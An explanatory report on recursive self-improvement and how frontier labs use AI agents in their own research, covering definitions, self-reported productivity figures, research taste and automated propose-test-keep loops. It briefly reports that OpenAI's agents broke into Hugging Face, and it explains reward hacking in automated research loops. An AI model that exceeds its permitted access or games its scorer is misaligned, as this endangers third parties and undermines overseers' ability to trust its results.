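# Recursive self-improvement and the organised use of AI in AI research

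## What is recursive self-improvement?

Recursive self-improvement (RSI) is a process in which AI systems help to build better AI systems, and each improved system contributes more to the next improvement. The idea dates from the 1960s, when no machine could do this. By 2026 the companies that train the most capable models had delegated much of their programming and experimental work to AI, and two of them, OpenAI and Anthropic, were publishing accounts of how much of this work AI was doing.

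Anthropic and OpenAI define RSI differently. Anthropic's essay *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) defines it as an AI system designing and developing its own successor with full autonomy, which other writers call full RSI. OpenAI's report *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (November 2026) defines it as the process by which AI accelerates the development of future AI systems. RSI is already happening by OpenAI's definition, but has not yet happened by Anthropic's.

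### How labs make a frontier model

A frontier model is one of the most capable AI models of its time. The frontier models discussed here are language models, which are programs whose behaviour depends on billions of adjustable numbers called weights.

Pre-training is the first stage of setting the model's weights. A training program feeds the model passages from an enormous body of text and has it predict what comes next, one fragment of a word at a time. The program then adjusts the weights slightly to raise the probability the model gives to the fragment that actually came next. After trillions of fragments, the model has learned grammar, facts and a fair amount of programming, but it only continues text.

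Reinforcement learning trains the model to do tasks. The model makes many attempts at, say, repairing a faulty program. A test suite, another model or a person scores each attempt, and the training program adjusts the model's weights to make the kinds of attempt that scored well more frequent. Developers call this, along with some other adjustments, post-training. Labs evaluate the model during and after training, testing what it can do, where it fails and whether it is dangerous. Deployment puts the model on servers where customers and the lab's own staff can use it. Running a trained model is called inference.

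All of this takes compute, the capacity of the chips that train, test and run models. A lab can get a better model by using more compute or by finding methods that get more out of the same compute. Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026) give rough figures for both in *From AGI to ASI*, a Google DeepMind report. The compute used in the largest training runs has grown about fourfold a year over the past decade. Better algorithms have cut the compute needed to reach a fixed level of performance by a factor of about three a year. These savings have come mostly from many small changes and only occasionally from a breakthrough. This matters for RSI because AI systems can contribute most easily to small improvements in methods.

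A model on its own only produces answers. An agent is a model running in a loop with tools. It reads a file or an error message, issues a command, sees the result and continues until it meets a stopping condition. The software that runs this loop, called the harness, supplies the instructions, tools, memory and stopping rule. Because the harness is ordinary code, an agent can edit it too. Chen, Wang and Qu (2026) define both terms in about this way in *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI*, a survey of 1,250 papers. They also define an evaluator, a term that much of the argument relies on, as anything that assigns a quality score to a piece of work, such as a proof checker, a set of tests, another model or a human reader.

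### The work of AI research, in six phases

AI research and development (AI R&D) covers all the work between a vague idea and a finished model. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in the field, found the standard American catalogue of occupations, O\*NET, far too coarse to list the tasks involved. The entry for the nearest occupation, computer and information research scientist, begins with analysing problems to develop solutions involving computer hardware and software, which describes nearly everything such a person does. Epoch AI's *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* (2026) instead lists more than sixty tasks in six phases.

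| Phase | What it covers | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Decide | What to work on, what to continue, where to put resources | Choosing whether to scale up a post-training recipe that did well in a small trial |
| Design | Research ideas and engineering specifications | Planning a comparison of two training methods |
| Build | Code and datasets | Writing the code for that comparison |
| Run | Training and evaluation runs, hardware, serving | Watching a training run and restoring it when it goes wrong |
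| Analyse | Results of experiments, behaviour of models, outside work | Finding out why a model scored poorly on a benchmark |
| Communicate | Findings, feedback, status, decisions | Writing a memo with the main takeaways |

Epoch AI considered sorting the tasks by pre-training, post-training and inference instead, but decided against it partly because jobs such as writing experiment code would have appeared under every heading. It also rates how far current AI automates each task, on a scale whose highest level is work with little or no human involvement. Its authors based the ratings on their own judgement and describe the list as a first attempt.

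A more fundamental limit, which Epoch AI acknowledges in a footnote, is that the list describes how people do AI research. Future systems might make progress in very different ways. Some tasks may become unnecessary, such as writing memos, because agents that can pass results to each other directly have little use for them.

The phases depend on one another. OpenAI's September 2026 report, *Research acceleration*, describes how an improvement reaches a core model. Researchers design it, write evaluations to judge it, build the infrastructure to test it at scale, catch bugs and unsafe behaviour during training, and then include it in a core training run if it succeeds. Failure at any step can hold up the whole process. An AI system that is excellent at building but poor at deciding will therefore speed up research by less than its coding ability suggests.

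### From Good to Yampolskiy

I. J. Good, a British mathematician who had worked with Alan Turing on wartime codebreaking, made the original argument in a 1965 paper, *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*. He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any human, however clever, in every intellectual activity. Because designing machines is one of those activities, an ultraintelligent machine could design a better machine than people can, and that machine could design a better one still. Good called this an intelligence explosion. He wrote that the first such machine would be the last invention people need make, provided that it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control, a condition that later retellings often omit.

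Most of Good's argument is hard to fault, but the step from "can design a better machine" to "explosion" is weak. If each new design is much harder to find than the one before, improvements can continue forever and still become very slow. Good did not work out what returns an explosion would require. Genewein and colleagues credit Ray Solomonoff, one of the founders of algorithmic information theory, with first discussing hyperbolic growth in this setting, in 1985. Under hyperbolic growth, the growth rate itself rises with the quantity that is growing. Genewein and colleagues call hyperbolic growth a strong assumption because frictions in real systems usually slow growth long before anything becomes infinite.

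Good did not describe a mechanism. Jürgen Schmidhuber, a computer scientist, proposed one in 2003 and named it the Gödel machine, after the logician Kurt Gödel, whose theorems rest on formulas that refer to themselves. A Gödel machine is a program that can rewrite any part of its own code. It starts with a formal description of its hardware, its software and what it knows of its surroundings, together with a utility function, a precise statement of what it should maximise. Part of the program searches for a proof that a rewrite would yield more expected utility than leaving the code alone and searching further. When it finds one, the machine carries out the rewrite. The machine can also rewrite the proof searcher, which is part of its code.

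This defines "improvement" clearly, since a change counts only if the machine has proved that it helps. But almost nobody can prove such things about useful software. For example, researchers have to run experiments to find out whether a new training method will produce a better language model. Recent agents that rewrite their own code therefore test each change instead of proving that it helps, which makes them practical but means they lack Schmidhuber's guarantee.

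Computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy's 2015 paper *From Seed AI to Technological Singularity via Recursively Self-Improving Software* distinguishes three terms. Self-modification is any change a program makes to its own code, whether or not the change improves it. For example, a computer virus may scramble its own code to avoid detection. Self-improvement makes the program better at its task within a fixed design, as when software tunes its own settings to suit its users. Recursive self-improvement requires that the program can completely replace its methods, repeatedly, and that each version is better than the last at producing the next.

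Current usage tends to drop that last condition. The meaning of "self" has also changed. Schmidhuber and Yampolskiy had in mind a single program working on itself. In a lab in 2026, one model helps the staff build a different model, with new weights and often a new design, which then helps with a third. Chen and colleagues observe that when AI does research, the improvement compounds across systems rather than within one. If anything improves itself, it is the line of models together with the lab around it.

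### The definitions now in use

Anthropic's essay presents RSI as the next stage in a sequence. Until 2023 the company's staff wrote code by hand. Chatbots then helped with snippets, coding agents began to edit whole files, and today's agents run code themselves and delegate hours of work to other agents. In the next stage, which Anthropic calls closing the loop, agents would be able to build and train models themselves. Anthropic writes that it is not there yet and that the outcome is not inevitable. The essay also refers several times to "full" recursive self-improvement. The adjective would be redundant if the term already meant complete autonomy, so even Anthropic seems to need a term that allows for degrees.

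OpenAI has changed how it uses the term. *OpenAI framework* (Buntz, 2025) reported that in April 2025 the company's safety policy discussed AI that might become recursively self-improving, and tied this to a major acceleration of AI R&D. That November, OpenAI's *AI progress and recommendations* still placed "systems capable of recursive self-improvement" in the future. A year later, the company published a report that defined RSI as a process of acceleration and gave indicators of it. It did not explain the change, but a likely reason is that it proposed that the law require labs to track and report RSI. A lab can report on a process as it advances, but has nothing to report about a system that builds its successor unaided until that system exists. OpenAI also uses the strong notion, which it calls full RSI. It wrote in the same report that readers should not take its reporting as an intention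 to pursue full RSI, and it had said in September that it did not know how to reach full, aligned RSI safely.

Press usage falls between the two. Fortune (2026) describes RSI as the idea that AI models can design and build the next, more capable generation "with little human intervention", but does not specify how little.

Genewein and colleagues focus more on feedback than on autonomy. If AI speeds up AI research, that research makes it possible to run more AI systems that are also faster and more capable, and these may speed up research again. They write that the effect would be largest with full automation but does not require it. AI can help design and code new systems. It can also curate or generate the data on which the next model trains, and they think it plausible that this is already happening. They treat cooperation among large collectives of agents as a separate pathway to higher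 capability from recursive improvement, and hold that the pathways may run in parallel.

Chen and colleagues complain that the literature's stock of terms (self-refine, self-reward, self-play, self-evolve) hides large differences in ambition, and they sort the work along two axes. One is what the system improves:

- its behaviour in deployment, for example by revising its own answers or editing its harness;
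- its weights, through training on data or scores that it generates;
- its evaluator;
- the research process itself.

The other axis is who validates the improvement. With a human in the loop, a person reviews each change. With a human on the loop, tests or a scoring model evaluate the changes, while people audit the results and control release. In a closed loop, the system generates, validates and applies its own changes without human review. In nearly all of the 1,250 papers, people at least audit the results.

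Chen and colleagues use this grid to draw a distinction that matches neither lab's. Bounded self-refinement improves a system against a fixed, external evaluator. Open-ended RSI changes both the system and the criteria or machinery of improvement, with no fixed external evaluator. An AI system that built its successor unaided, but measured it by tests that people had written and locked, would meet Anthropic's definition but would still look bounded to Chen and colleagues. Their survey is a sample, one person did the classifying, and they acknowledge that the most advanced practice is visible only through what labs choose to publish. These weaknesses don't undermine the distinction, because it doesn't depend on the survey's counts.

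### Three claims that people run together

Someone who says that AI is improving itself may be making any of three claims. The weakest is assistance, which means that AI systems help people do AI research. A stronger claim is compounding, which means that this help produces better AI, which then helps more. The strongest is autonomy, which means that the process continues without people. People regularly cite evidence for one claim when arguing for another.

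Anthropic tests each new version of its model, Claude, by giving it a program that trains a small AI model and asking it to make the program run as fast as possible. The program must still pass every test that checks whether it works properly. Claude rewrites the code, runs it, times it and tries again. In May 2025, Claude Opus 4 reached an average speed-up of about 3 times. In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview reached about 52 times. Anthropic estimates that a skilled human researcher would need four to eight hours to reach 4 times.

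**Assistance.** The result shows that the agent can do a piece of research work very well. For assistance to hold, the lab must also use the faster code for training it wants done, and this must save more time than staff spend setting up the task and checking the outcome. Anthropic warns against reading the multiple as a real-world training speed-up, since it depends heavily on how inefficient the starting code was. The claim is still easy to accept, because it is modest and has broader support. Anthropic says that delegating AI development to AI is speeding up its work, and OpenAI reported in September that many of its staff had the same impression, though both companies are describing themselves.

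**Compounding.** The rise from 3 to 52 shows that later models are better at the task, but it doesn't establish that recursion is the cause. Mythos Preview's skill might come from more chips, more data and human ideas, with little help from earlier versions of Claude. Improvement compounds only if the speed-up that one model finds is used to make the next model better than it would otherwise have been, and the next model then finds improvements that the first could not. The only direct test would be a comparison with a lab that lacked the AI help, and no such lab exists.

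Another limitation is that the test gives every model the same unoptimised code, which Anthropic chose so that results could be compared directly. In a real loop, the second agent would inherit code that the first had already sped up, and would have to find further improvements. The test can therefore measure whether models are getting better at optimising code, but not whether improvements would keep accumulating once the easy ones had been made.

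**Autonomy.** In the test, people chose the problem, wrote the correctness checks and decided to measure speed. To replace them, an AI system would have to identify training speed as the bottleneck worth working on, write checks that would catch a fast program that trains a worse model, decide to adopt the new code, launch the next full training run, evaluate the resulting model and use it in the following round. In Epoch AI's terms, the agent does some of the building, running and analysing, while people still do the deciding.

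Both labs also locate the gap there. Anthropic reports that Claude can match or outperform skilled people at executing a well-specified experiment but still falls well short in choosing goals. OpenAI said in September that people set its research priorities, judge which ideas to pursue and decide whether to scale, pause or deploy. This division may be starting to become less clear. According to Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la...* (2026), an account of OpenAI's November report, pre-training researchers credited every core idea behind the model GPT-6 Astra to people. For its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, some described ideas they had developed in conversation with Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, and one said his main idea began to work well only after Codex suggested a change. Researchers in post-training and safety monitoring still credited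 people with all the ideas they named. These accounts rely on a small group's memory of who thought of what, which is hard to reconstruct even between two human colleagues.

Compounding and autonomy do not imply each other. *ReSI* (Zheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes an automated loop that makes language models safer. In each round, the system attacks a model and uses the successful attacks to search for a training recipe. The safest resulting version that has kept its other abilities becomes the target of the next round. Across four models, the average success rate of one demanding kind of attack, which was not used in the training, fell from 86 to 31 per cent. Zheng and colleagues call the loop recursive in a bounded sense, because only the target model changes while the search procedure and the tests stay fixed. The loop can run without a person doing the research, but making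 the target safer does not improve the system's ability to search. It is also possible for people at a lab to approve every decision while each model speeds up work on the next by more than the previous model did. Anthropic treats this as a separate scenario and thinks it is the likely one.

### Is it already happening?

The answer follows from which of the claims a definition demands.

| Definition of RSI | What it demands | Status in late 2026 |
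|---|---|---|
| AI accelerates the development of future AI (OpenAI, November 2026) | Assistance | Present, by the labs' own accounts |
| Improvement against a fixed external evaluator (Chen and colleagues, who call it bounded self-refinement and not RSI) | A reliable score | Present, and common industrial practice |
| Each improved system contributes more to the next | Compounding | In dispute |
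| AI designs and builds the next generation with little human intervention (Fortune) | Most of autonomy | Absent |
| AI autonomously designs and develops its successor (Anthropic, June 2026) | Autonomy | Absent, as Anthropic says |
| The system also changes its own criteria of improvement (Chen and colleagues) | Autonomy and an evaluator of its own | Absent |

Some writers apply Good's term "intelligence explosion" to what the first row describes. The newsletter *Monday AI Radar 12*, recommending an essay by the policy writer Dean Ball, said that the intelligence explosion had begun, on the grounds that AI was meaningfully accelerating its own development. That premise is fair, but an intelligence explosion also requires the gains to compound strongly.

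A lab can measure against OpenAI's definition today, but the definition sets no minimum acceleration. A tool that saved every researcher ten minutes a week would qualify, so readers learn almost nothing from a claim that RSI is present unless it includes the size of the acceleration. Anthropic's definition is too strict. Under it, a lab that automated nearly everything and worked several times faster would still not have RSI if two people chose the projects.

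Anthropic argues that even if Claude never acquires research taste (the judgement about which problems matter, which results to trust and when to give up on an approach), its evidence implies "compounding acceleration". It reasons that people would spend their time on the small share of work that sets direction while Claude did the rest, so each person would steer far more research than before. This supports a large gain, but not quite a compounding one. Once Claude has taken over everything except direction, the next model cannot take over much more, so any further acceleration has to come from each new model doing the same share of the work better, faster or more cheaply.

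## What do AI systems already do inside AI labs?

Agents at the leading labs now write code, monitor training runs and answer many of the technical questions researchers used to ask colleagues. They contribute much less to deciding what to try. The most detailed evidence comes from OpenAI's two reports on research acceleration, published in September and November 2026, and Anthropic's essay of June 2026. All of it is self-reported, and both companies sell the tools they describe.

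Fortune (2026) noted that Anthropic published its essay while preparing to go public. *RSI Is the New AGI*, an article collecting outside reactions to the essay, quotes Ethan Mollick, a Wharton business professor, who saw some marketing in it along with "a lot of very sincere beliefs". Results that the companies had no commercial reason to publish deserve more weight. For example, OpenAI reported low success rates for several kinds of engineering, and Anthropic reported a test in which its models usually proposed worse next steps than its researchers had taken.

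### How much work researchers give to agents

OpenAI measures agents' running time in agent-workdays, each equal to eight hours of work by one agent. OpenAI reported that its research organisation used 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday in mid-August 2026. Before June, agents' total running time was lower than the total time people worked. OpenAI calls everyone in its research organisation a "researcher", including people who build infrastructure or manage projects.

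By October the figure was 5.7 agent-workdays per researcher per calendar day, eleven times the level in May, according to Infobae. The August figure of 3.1 was per working day. If researchers work five days a week, the October figure is about 8 per working day, so use grew faster between August and October than a direct comparison of 3.1 and 5.7 would show.

Running time is also a poor guide to output. An agent that spends eight hours on a mistaken approach adds a full agent-workday to the total. eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here* similarly notes that the 3.1 figure measures how much work OpenAI hands to agents, not how many researchers they could replace. Much of the growth comes from people running several agents at once. By mid-October, more than two thirds of researchers were running at least four agents at once at some point in the day, and over a tenth at least sixteen, according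 to the Russian-language news report *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026). OpenAI's counts of simultaneous agents include those started by other agents.

OpenAI also reports the daily value of each researcher's agent use, at the prices it charges outside customers.

| Researcher | Mid-August 2026 | September 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
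| Median | over $600 | $1,500 | $2,400 |
| 90th percentile | over $7,000 | $11,000 | $23,000 |

These figures imply that a minority of staff accounts for most of the use. In October, everyone in the top tenth used at least $23,000 a day, and everyone in the bottom half used at most $2,400. The top tenth therefore used at least 1.9 times as much as the entire bottom half, and probably more.

Sums based on list prices are less precise than they look. List prices differ from what the work costs OpenAI, and they change for reasons unrelated to how much work researchers delegate. For instance, OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* lists the new model's input and output at 20 per cent below the price of GPT-6 Astra's. A researcher who switched models and used the same amount of text would appear to be using agents less.

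The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Says Its Team Relies on AI Coding Agents For More Work* cites the September report's figure of a 124-fold rise since December in agent output for the typical research employee. The rise is so large mostly because the median researcher was using agents only modestly at the beginning of the year.

OpenAI also asked 101 members of its research staff what they would give up to keep frontier coding agents for three months. The median answer was 30 per cent of their team's compute or, in a separate question, 40 per cent of its headcount. In another internal poll, described by Infobae, 27 of 28 researchers preferred working with the latest internal model to working with a mid-career human engineer and a model from 2024. The questions were hypothetical. The answers are good evidence that researchers value agents very highly, but much weaker evidence of how much more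 research they complete with them.

### How often agents succeed without help

OpenAI estimates that between March and October 2026, the share of research tasks that agents completed on their own rose from 23 to 46 per cent for tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13 to 35 per cent for tasks that would take four to eight hours.

OpenAI says in its summary that agents complete "nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks". This counts only the tasks that researchers chose to give to agents, though the wording could easily suggest all tasks of that length in the lab. Researchers presumably keep back many tasks they expect an agent to fail.

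This is also why OpenAI cautions that some of the improvement may come from changes in what researchers delegate. Suppose agents succeed at 60 per cent of easy tasks and 10 per cent of hard ones. If easy tasks make up 26 per cent of what researchers delegate, the overall success rate is 23 per cent. If that share rises to 72 per cent, the overall rate rises to 46 per cent, although the agents are no better. Sorting tasks by length doesn't solve this, because two three-hour tasks can differ greatly in difficulty.

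Changes in the task mix could also hide some of the improvement. OpenAI said in September that researchers were increasingly delegating higher-level and longer work, which would lower the success rate. The task mix seems unlikely to explain the whole rise, since the rate more than doubled for the longer tasks too, but nobody outside the company can work out how much it explains.

The September report used a looser measure. An AI classifier judged whether agents had succeeded at tasks whose outcome OpenAI could determine, and a task could count as a success even if a researcher had helped. Over the preceding six months, more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks involved at least one human intervention.

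In the same report, OpenAI announced that it had reached its goal of an automated research intern, which it defines as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. A year earlier, Sam Altman, the company's chief executive, had set a deadline of September 2026. The claim is compatible with a success rate of 35 per cent on tasks of less than a day, because the definition sets no minimum success rate. But a human intern who finished about a third of such tasks unaided would need to have all their work checked.

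Averages hide large differences between kinds of work. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* and the Russian report give several rates that are not in OpenAI's own summary. The rates for communication, analysis and research infrastructure cover August to October 2026.

| Kind of work at OpenAI | Agents' success rate (self-reported) |
|---|---|
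| Monitoring training runs | 79% |
| Answering technical questions | 72% |
| Communication | 69% |
| Analysis | 58% |
| Building research infrastructure | 43% |
| Launching training runs | 35% |
| Building environments for training and evaluation | 29% |
| Writing code for inference and serving | 25% |

The rate for environments is especially relevant to RSI because it shows that agents are still unreliable at one of the jobs that most directly shape their successors. An environment is the simulated workplace in which a model practises or takes a test, such as a copy of a software project with a set of checks. A faulty one can reward the next model for the wrong behaviour or make a bad model look good.

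### Writing code

Anthropic reports that Claude wrote more than 80 per cent of the code merged into the company's main codebase in May 2026. The share was in the low single digits before February 2025, when Anthropic released a preview of its coding agent, Claude Code. The company's leaders have given a higher estimate, 90 per cent or more, but that includes scripts and experimental code. Anthropic considers the 80 per cent figure conservative because its system for attributing code misses some of Claude's work. The remainder also includes lines that other software generated, so people wrote less than 20 per cent by hand.

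The typical Anthropic engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. Anthropic says this figure almost certainly overstates the productivity gain, since it counts lines and ignores their quality. An agent may also write 200 lines for a task that a careful programmer would do in 50.

AI can write nearly all of a lab's code while engineers remain closely involved in most of the work. The 80 per cent figure is a share of merged code, whereas OpenAI's success rate of 25 per cent for inference and serving code, besides coming from a different company, counts only tasks completed without help. If an agent writes a thousand lines, and an engineer then finds a mistake and tells it to rewrite fifty of them, the agent has written every line that the company merges but has not completed the task without help.

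Anthropic also measures how often its coding agent succeeds unaided. A Claude model reads the record of a coding session and counts it as successful if the agent clearly did what the user wanted without needing correction. On the most open-ended tasks, where the engineer isn't sure what the answer will look like, the success rate was 76 per cent in May 2026, up 50 percentage points in six months. Anthropic sorts tasks by open-endedness and OpenAI sorts them by length, and each company uses its own judge. Anthropic's rate is far above OpenAI's rates for long tasks, but because of these differences we can't tell from the rates which company has the better agent.

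Anthropic's staff disagree about the quality of Claude's code. Many think it was worse than human code in late 2025 and about as good by June 2026, judged by whether another engineer can understand it and build on it. Human review has become a constraint as the volume of code has grown. An automated Claude reviewer now also reads each proposed change before engineers can merge it. When Anthropic ran this reviewer on past changes, it found that the reviewer would have caught about a third of the bugs behind earlier incidents on claude.ai.

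Some of the code is for jobs that people would never have done. In April 2026 Claude made more than 800 fixes that cut one class of errors in Anthropic's interface for software developers by a factor of a thousand. The engineer in charge estimated that a person would have needed four years to do this. Without Claude the company would probably have left the errors alone, so the estimate is not a measure of labour saved.

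Agents do best when a computer can score each attempt. The clearest example is Claude Mythos Preview's roughly 52-fold speed-up of a small training program. That multiple doesn't show how much a lab's real training would speed up, because it depends on how much time the original program wasted. Removing the waste from a program that wastes 98 per cent of its running time makes it 50 times as fast, but if engineers have already tuned the program so that it wastes only 20 per cent, the gain is 1.25 times. A lab's main training code is presumably much closer to the second case.

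### Running and analysing experiments

OpenAI's agents succeed most often at monitoring training runs. A large run can last for weeks, and someone has to notice when a machine fails or the model stops learning. Agents suit this work because they can read logs at any hour and the question they have to answer is usually narrow. They succeed less than half as often at launching runs. A likely reason is that a launch depends on many settings that must all be right at once, some of which may be known only to a colleague.

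When a routine upgrade at Anthropic began to crash tens of thousands of training jobs, an engineer gave Claude a little text about the problem and access to the computing cluster. Claude examined the running jobs, tested the environment settings one at a time and traced the crashes to a single obscure debugging flag. It then reproduced the fault reliably and confirmed a fix. The work took about two hours, and Anthropic estimates that it would have taken two to three days of human effort. The company chose this example to illustrate a success, so it is weak evidence of how often agents succeed at such tasks.

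OpenAI's researchers are also running more experiments. The number per active experimenter in August 2026 was the highest in data going back to January 2025. The rise accompanied wider use of Codex, but the company notes that its available compute had also grown significantly. With more compute, researchers would probably have run more experiments even without agents. TechRadar adds that testing experimental tools, which used to take several days, now takes one day.

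Agents have changed how researchers get help. Several OpenAI teams have held office hours for colleagues whose experiments wouldn't run. Attendance fell during 2026, and one team stopped holding them. Posts to one of the main internal support channels also declined, and OpenAI knows of no other human-run channel that took over the questions. This is some of the better evidence in the September report because it concerns what people did, not what they thought of the tools. It doesn't show that the agents' answers were as good as a colleague's.

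One Anthropic employee described a drawback of the same change. Work there had depended on small favours, such as helping someone get a script running, and each favour made colleagues more aware of one another. The employee wrote that Claude is faster and leaves no one owing a favour, but that each request to it is "a lost bid for human collaboration".

The rates for analysis and communication, 58 and 69 per cent, are higher than those for engineering, but they may overstate the agents' performance. A wrong conclusion in a plausible memo can be harder to notice than a broken program, which often fails visibly. TechRadar reports that apparently finished assignments can contain mistakes that take people a lot of work to correct. Some OpenAI researchers complained of "AI slop", low-quality output that they had to review closely before scaling up an experiment.

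### Choosing what to do next

High-level planning made up a minimal fraction of the text that OpenAI's agents produced between January and August 2026. Text output is an imperfect measure of how much planning agents do, because a decision to abandon a project may take one sentence while the code for a single experiment may take thousands of lines. Planning would therefore have a small share even if agents did all of it. However, OpenAI's other evidence also suggests that agents have a limited role in planning. Its researchers consider themselves better than agents at picking promising directions and at judging code, data and scientific writing. People were also in charge of most work at Anthropic, where, by the company's own ratings, Claude led 26 per cent of AI R&D in August, always under human supervision.

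People also decide how to divide their own effort. The number of workweeks that OpenAI's staff documented in safety and alignment rose by 77 per cent between January and September, the largest absolute increase in any major research area. The company attributes this to new hires and researchers moving from other work. Growth picked up after July, when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, which prompted people at the company to change their priorities.

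Agents may be starting to contribute ideas, at least in pre-training. OpenAI's researchers developed some of the pre-training ideas behind GPT-6.2 Astra in conversation with Codex, and Infobae reports that one of them credited Codex with finding key insights. A researcher still had to recognise that a suggestion was worth testing. It would be useful to know how many bad suggestions these researchers rejected, because a system that offers one good idea in fifty needs much more human judgement than one that offers one in three.

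Anthropic has tested this kind of judgement more directly. It reviewed real sessions from January to March 2026 in which researchers worked with Claude on open-ended problems, such as finding out why a training run kept crashing. It identified 129 moments when the researcher temporarily led the work off course. It then gave various Claude models only the session up to that point and asked what they would do next. A separate Claude, which could see how the session had ended, judged whether the model or the researcher had proposed the better step. Claude Opus 4.5, the company's best model in November 2025, won 51 per cent of the time. Mythos Preview won 64 per cent in April 2026.

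Anthropic deliberately selected moments at which the researchers had chosen badly, and says that the test is not a like-for-like comparison. The 64 per cent figure is therefore not enough to show that the model has better judgement than the researchers. To check the judge for bias, Anthropic ran the same test on a separate set of 127 moments at which the researcher's next move had been strong. The judge preferred the models' suggestions only about 20 per cent of the time in that set.

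To combine the two results, suppose a model wins 64 per cent of the time when the researcher is about to take a detour and 20 per cent when the researcher is about to make a strong move. It would win more than half of all decisions only if detours made up more than about 68 per cent of them. Few researchers can take detours that often and still finish a project. The model could still be valuable as a second opinion, but the researcher would need judgement to know when to follow its advice.

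The judge's hindsight also affects both results, because the judge has the outcome of the researcher's choice but not of the model's alternative, which nobody tried. Almost any different suggestion may look attractive at a detour, where the researcher's choice is known to have failed. A good alternative may also look worse than the researcher's choice at a strong move, because that choice is known to have worked. The true gap between models and researchers may therefore be smaller than the control test suggests, and the models' advantage at detours may also be smaller than it appears.

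The improvement from 51 to 64 per cent is more informative, because every model was tested on the same 129 moments and scored by the same kind of judge. With a sample of that size, each figure has a margin of error of about 8 or 9 percentage points either way. The rise is probably real, but its size is uncertain.

### Is research taste a lasting human advantage?

Agents are far better at carrying out research than at choosing what to research. People disagree about whether this will last, including within the labs. One OpenAI pre-training researcher said he thought he knew better than the models which ideas deserved attention, but was not at all sure this would remain true for long.

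Anthropic's essay considers whether AI models will acquire research taste, the judgement that separates a great researcher from a competent one. It acknowledges that more compute and data may not produce this judgement. Progress would then need a new idea, perhaps a replacement for the Transformer, the design on which current frontier models are based. But the essay also argues that research taste may be one more ability that models lack for a while and then acquire, just as they learned to explain why a joke is funny, solve linguistic riddles and reason about what other people believe.

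These precedents are encouraging but not very close. The internet has many jokes and explanations of them, but far less material about which research projects a lab considered, why it chose one, and what would have happened had it chosen another. Published papers mostly describe the projects that worked. However, labs hold private records of their failures, and every session between a researcher and an agent adds to them.

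Anthropic also argues that research taste matters less than people think. Ideas as important as the Transformer arrive years apart, and most progress in between comes from scaling something up, seeing what breaks and fixing it. If so, a lab could make up for mediocre taste by having agents test many ideas.

This works only when a test takes little compute and gives a reliable result. A lab can try a hundred small changes on a small model, but it can't run its largest training run a hundred times, and some methods that help a small model don't help a large one. Somebody has to decide which results justify a large training run, and having more ideas makes that decision harder. Anthropic says its employees, working with capable models, now produce far more ideas and initiatives than the company can pursue.

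Models will probably learn to steer an investigation well before they learn to set a research agenda, because reinforcement learning needs many decisions with a score for each. A lab makes thousands of choices about the next step in an investigation and can often tell within hours how they turned out. Anthropic's next-step test already scores such choices with hindsight, and a lab could use a similar method for training. Anthropic's example of a question for its most senior staff is "What should the team build next quarter?" A lab answers that question only a few times a year for each team, waits months for the result, and even then can't easily separate a good choice from good execution.

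## Can AI systems run a research project from start to finish?

AI agents can run a research project without help when a computer can score each result. Several groups showed this in 2026 by letting agents work for days on problems where the goal was to improve a numerical score. In an independent test where experts judged the results instead, the agents did all the engineering and wrote two papers, but the experts rejected both.

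### The propose-test-keep loop

Almost all automated research systems use some version of the same procedure. The agent starts with something that already works, such as a program that trains a small language model, and then follows these steps:

1. Propose a change, such as larger adjustments to the weights early in training.
2. Write the code for it.
3. Run the experiment.
4. Score the result, for example by how well the trained model predicts text it has not seen.
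5. Keep the change if the score beats the best so far, and otherwise discard it.
6. Record the change and its score, so that later proposals can draw on them.
7. Go back to the first step, until the budget runs out.

People supply the goal, the scorer and the budget, and usually the rule for which changes to keep. Within these limits the agent may try things no person would have thought of, but it can't decide that the problem is uninteresting or that the score measures the wrong thing.

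The loop can break at almost every step. The new code may crash. An agent that always builds on its best version can spend its whole budget refining an approach that has little room for improvement. The record may also grow too long for the model to read at once.

The most serious problems are in the scoring. An agent may find a way to raise the score without doing what people wanted. This is known as reward hacking, and it becomes a safety risk when the loop is building a more capable model. Random variation can also look like progress. If an agent tries 99 changes that make no difference, and the scores vary randomly with a standard deviation of about 0.01, the best score will be about 0.025 above the true level, and the agent will keep a worthless change. Researchers can detect this by testing the final version on problems that weren't used to select it.

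Shen, Burkhardt and colleagues (2026) observe in *Who evaluates the evaluator* that self-improving systems tend to get better for a while and then plateau. Where they plateau depends on how good the system is and on how well its developers measure improvement.

### Agents that rewrite their own harness

The Darwin Gödel Machine, which Jenny Zhang, Jeff Clune and colleagues published in May 2025, applied this loop to an agent's own code. Schmidhuber's Gödel machine needed a proof that a rewrite would help, whereas the Darwin version tests the rewritten agent on coding problems. It keeps an archive of agents, each a rewrite of an earlier one, so the search can branch.

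Srikanth, Zhao and colleagues (2026) point out in *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents* that this design uses skill at software engineering as a stand-in for skill at improving an agent. This is plausible because an agent that is better at fixing programs should be better at fixing itself. But the loop was incomplete, since some parts of the search process stayed the same throughout, as Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) note in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*

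Srikanth and colleagues work at Weco AI, which builds research agents. Their system, AIDE², scores agents directly on AI research tasks. Weco announced it on 14 July 2026, according to Noqta's *AIDE²* (2026).

AIDE² has one loop inside another. In the inner loop, a research agent receives a program and a score to improve. The tasks include training models, solving optimisation puzzles like those in programming contests, and improving the harness of another agent. The research agent edits the program until it has spent a fixed number of dollars, then submits one version. In the outer loop, another agent reads the research agent's code and the results of earlier rewrites, and proposes a new rewrite. The rewritten research agent then works through all the tasks and receives a grade:

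g(a) = (r₁ + r₂ + … + r_T) / T

Here *a* is the research agent, *T* is the number of tasks, and each *r* is the score of the program the agent submitted for one task. AIDE² keeps a rewrite only if its grade is higher than the best so far.

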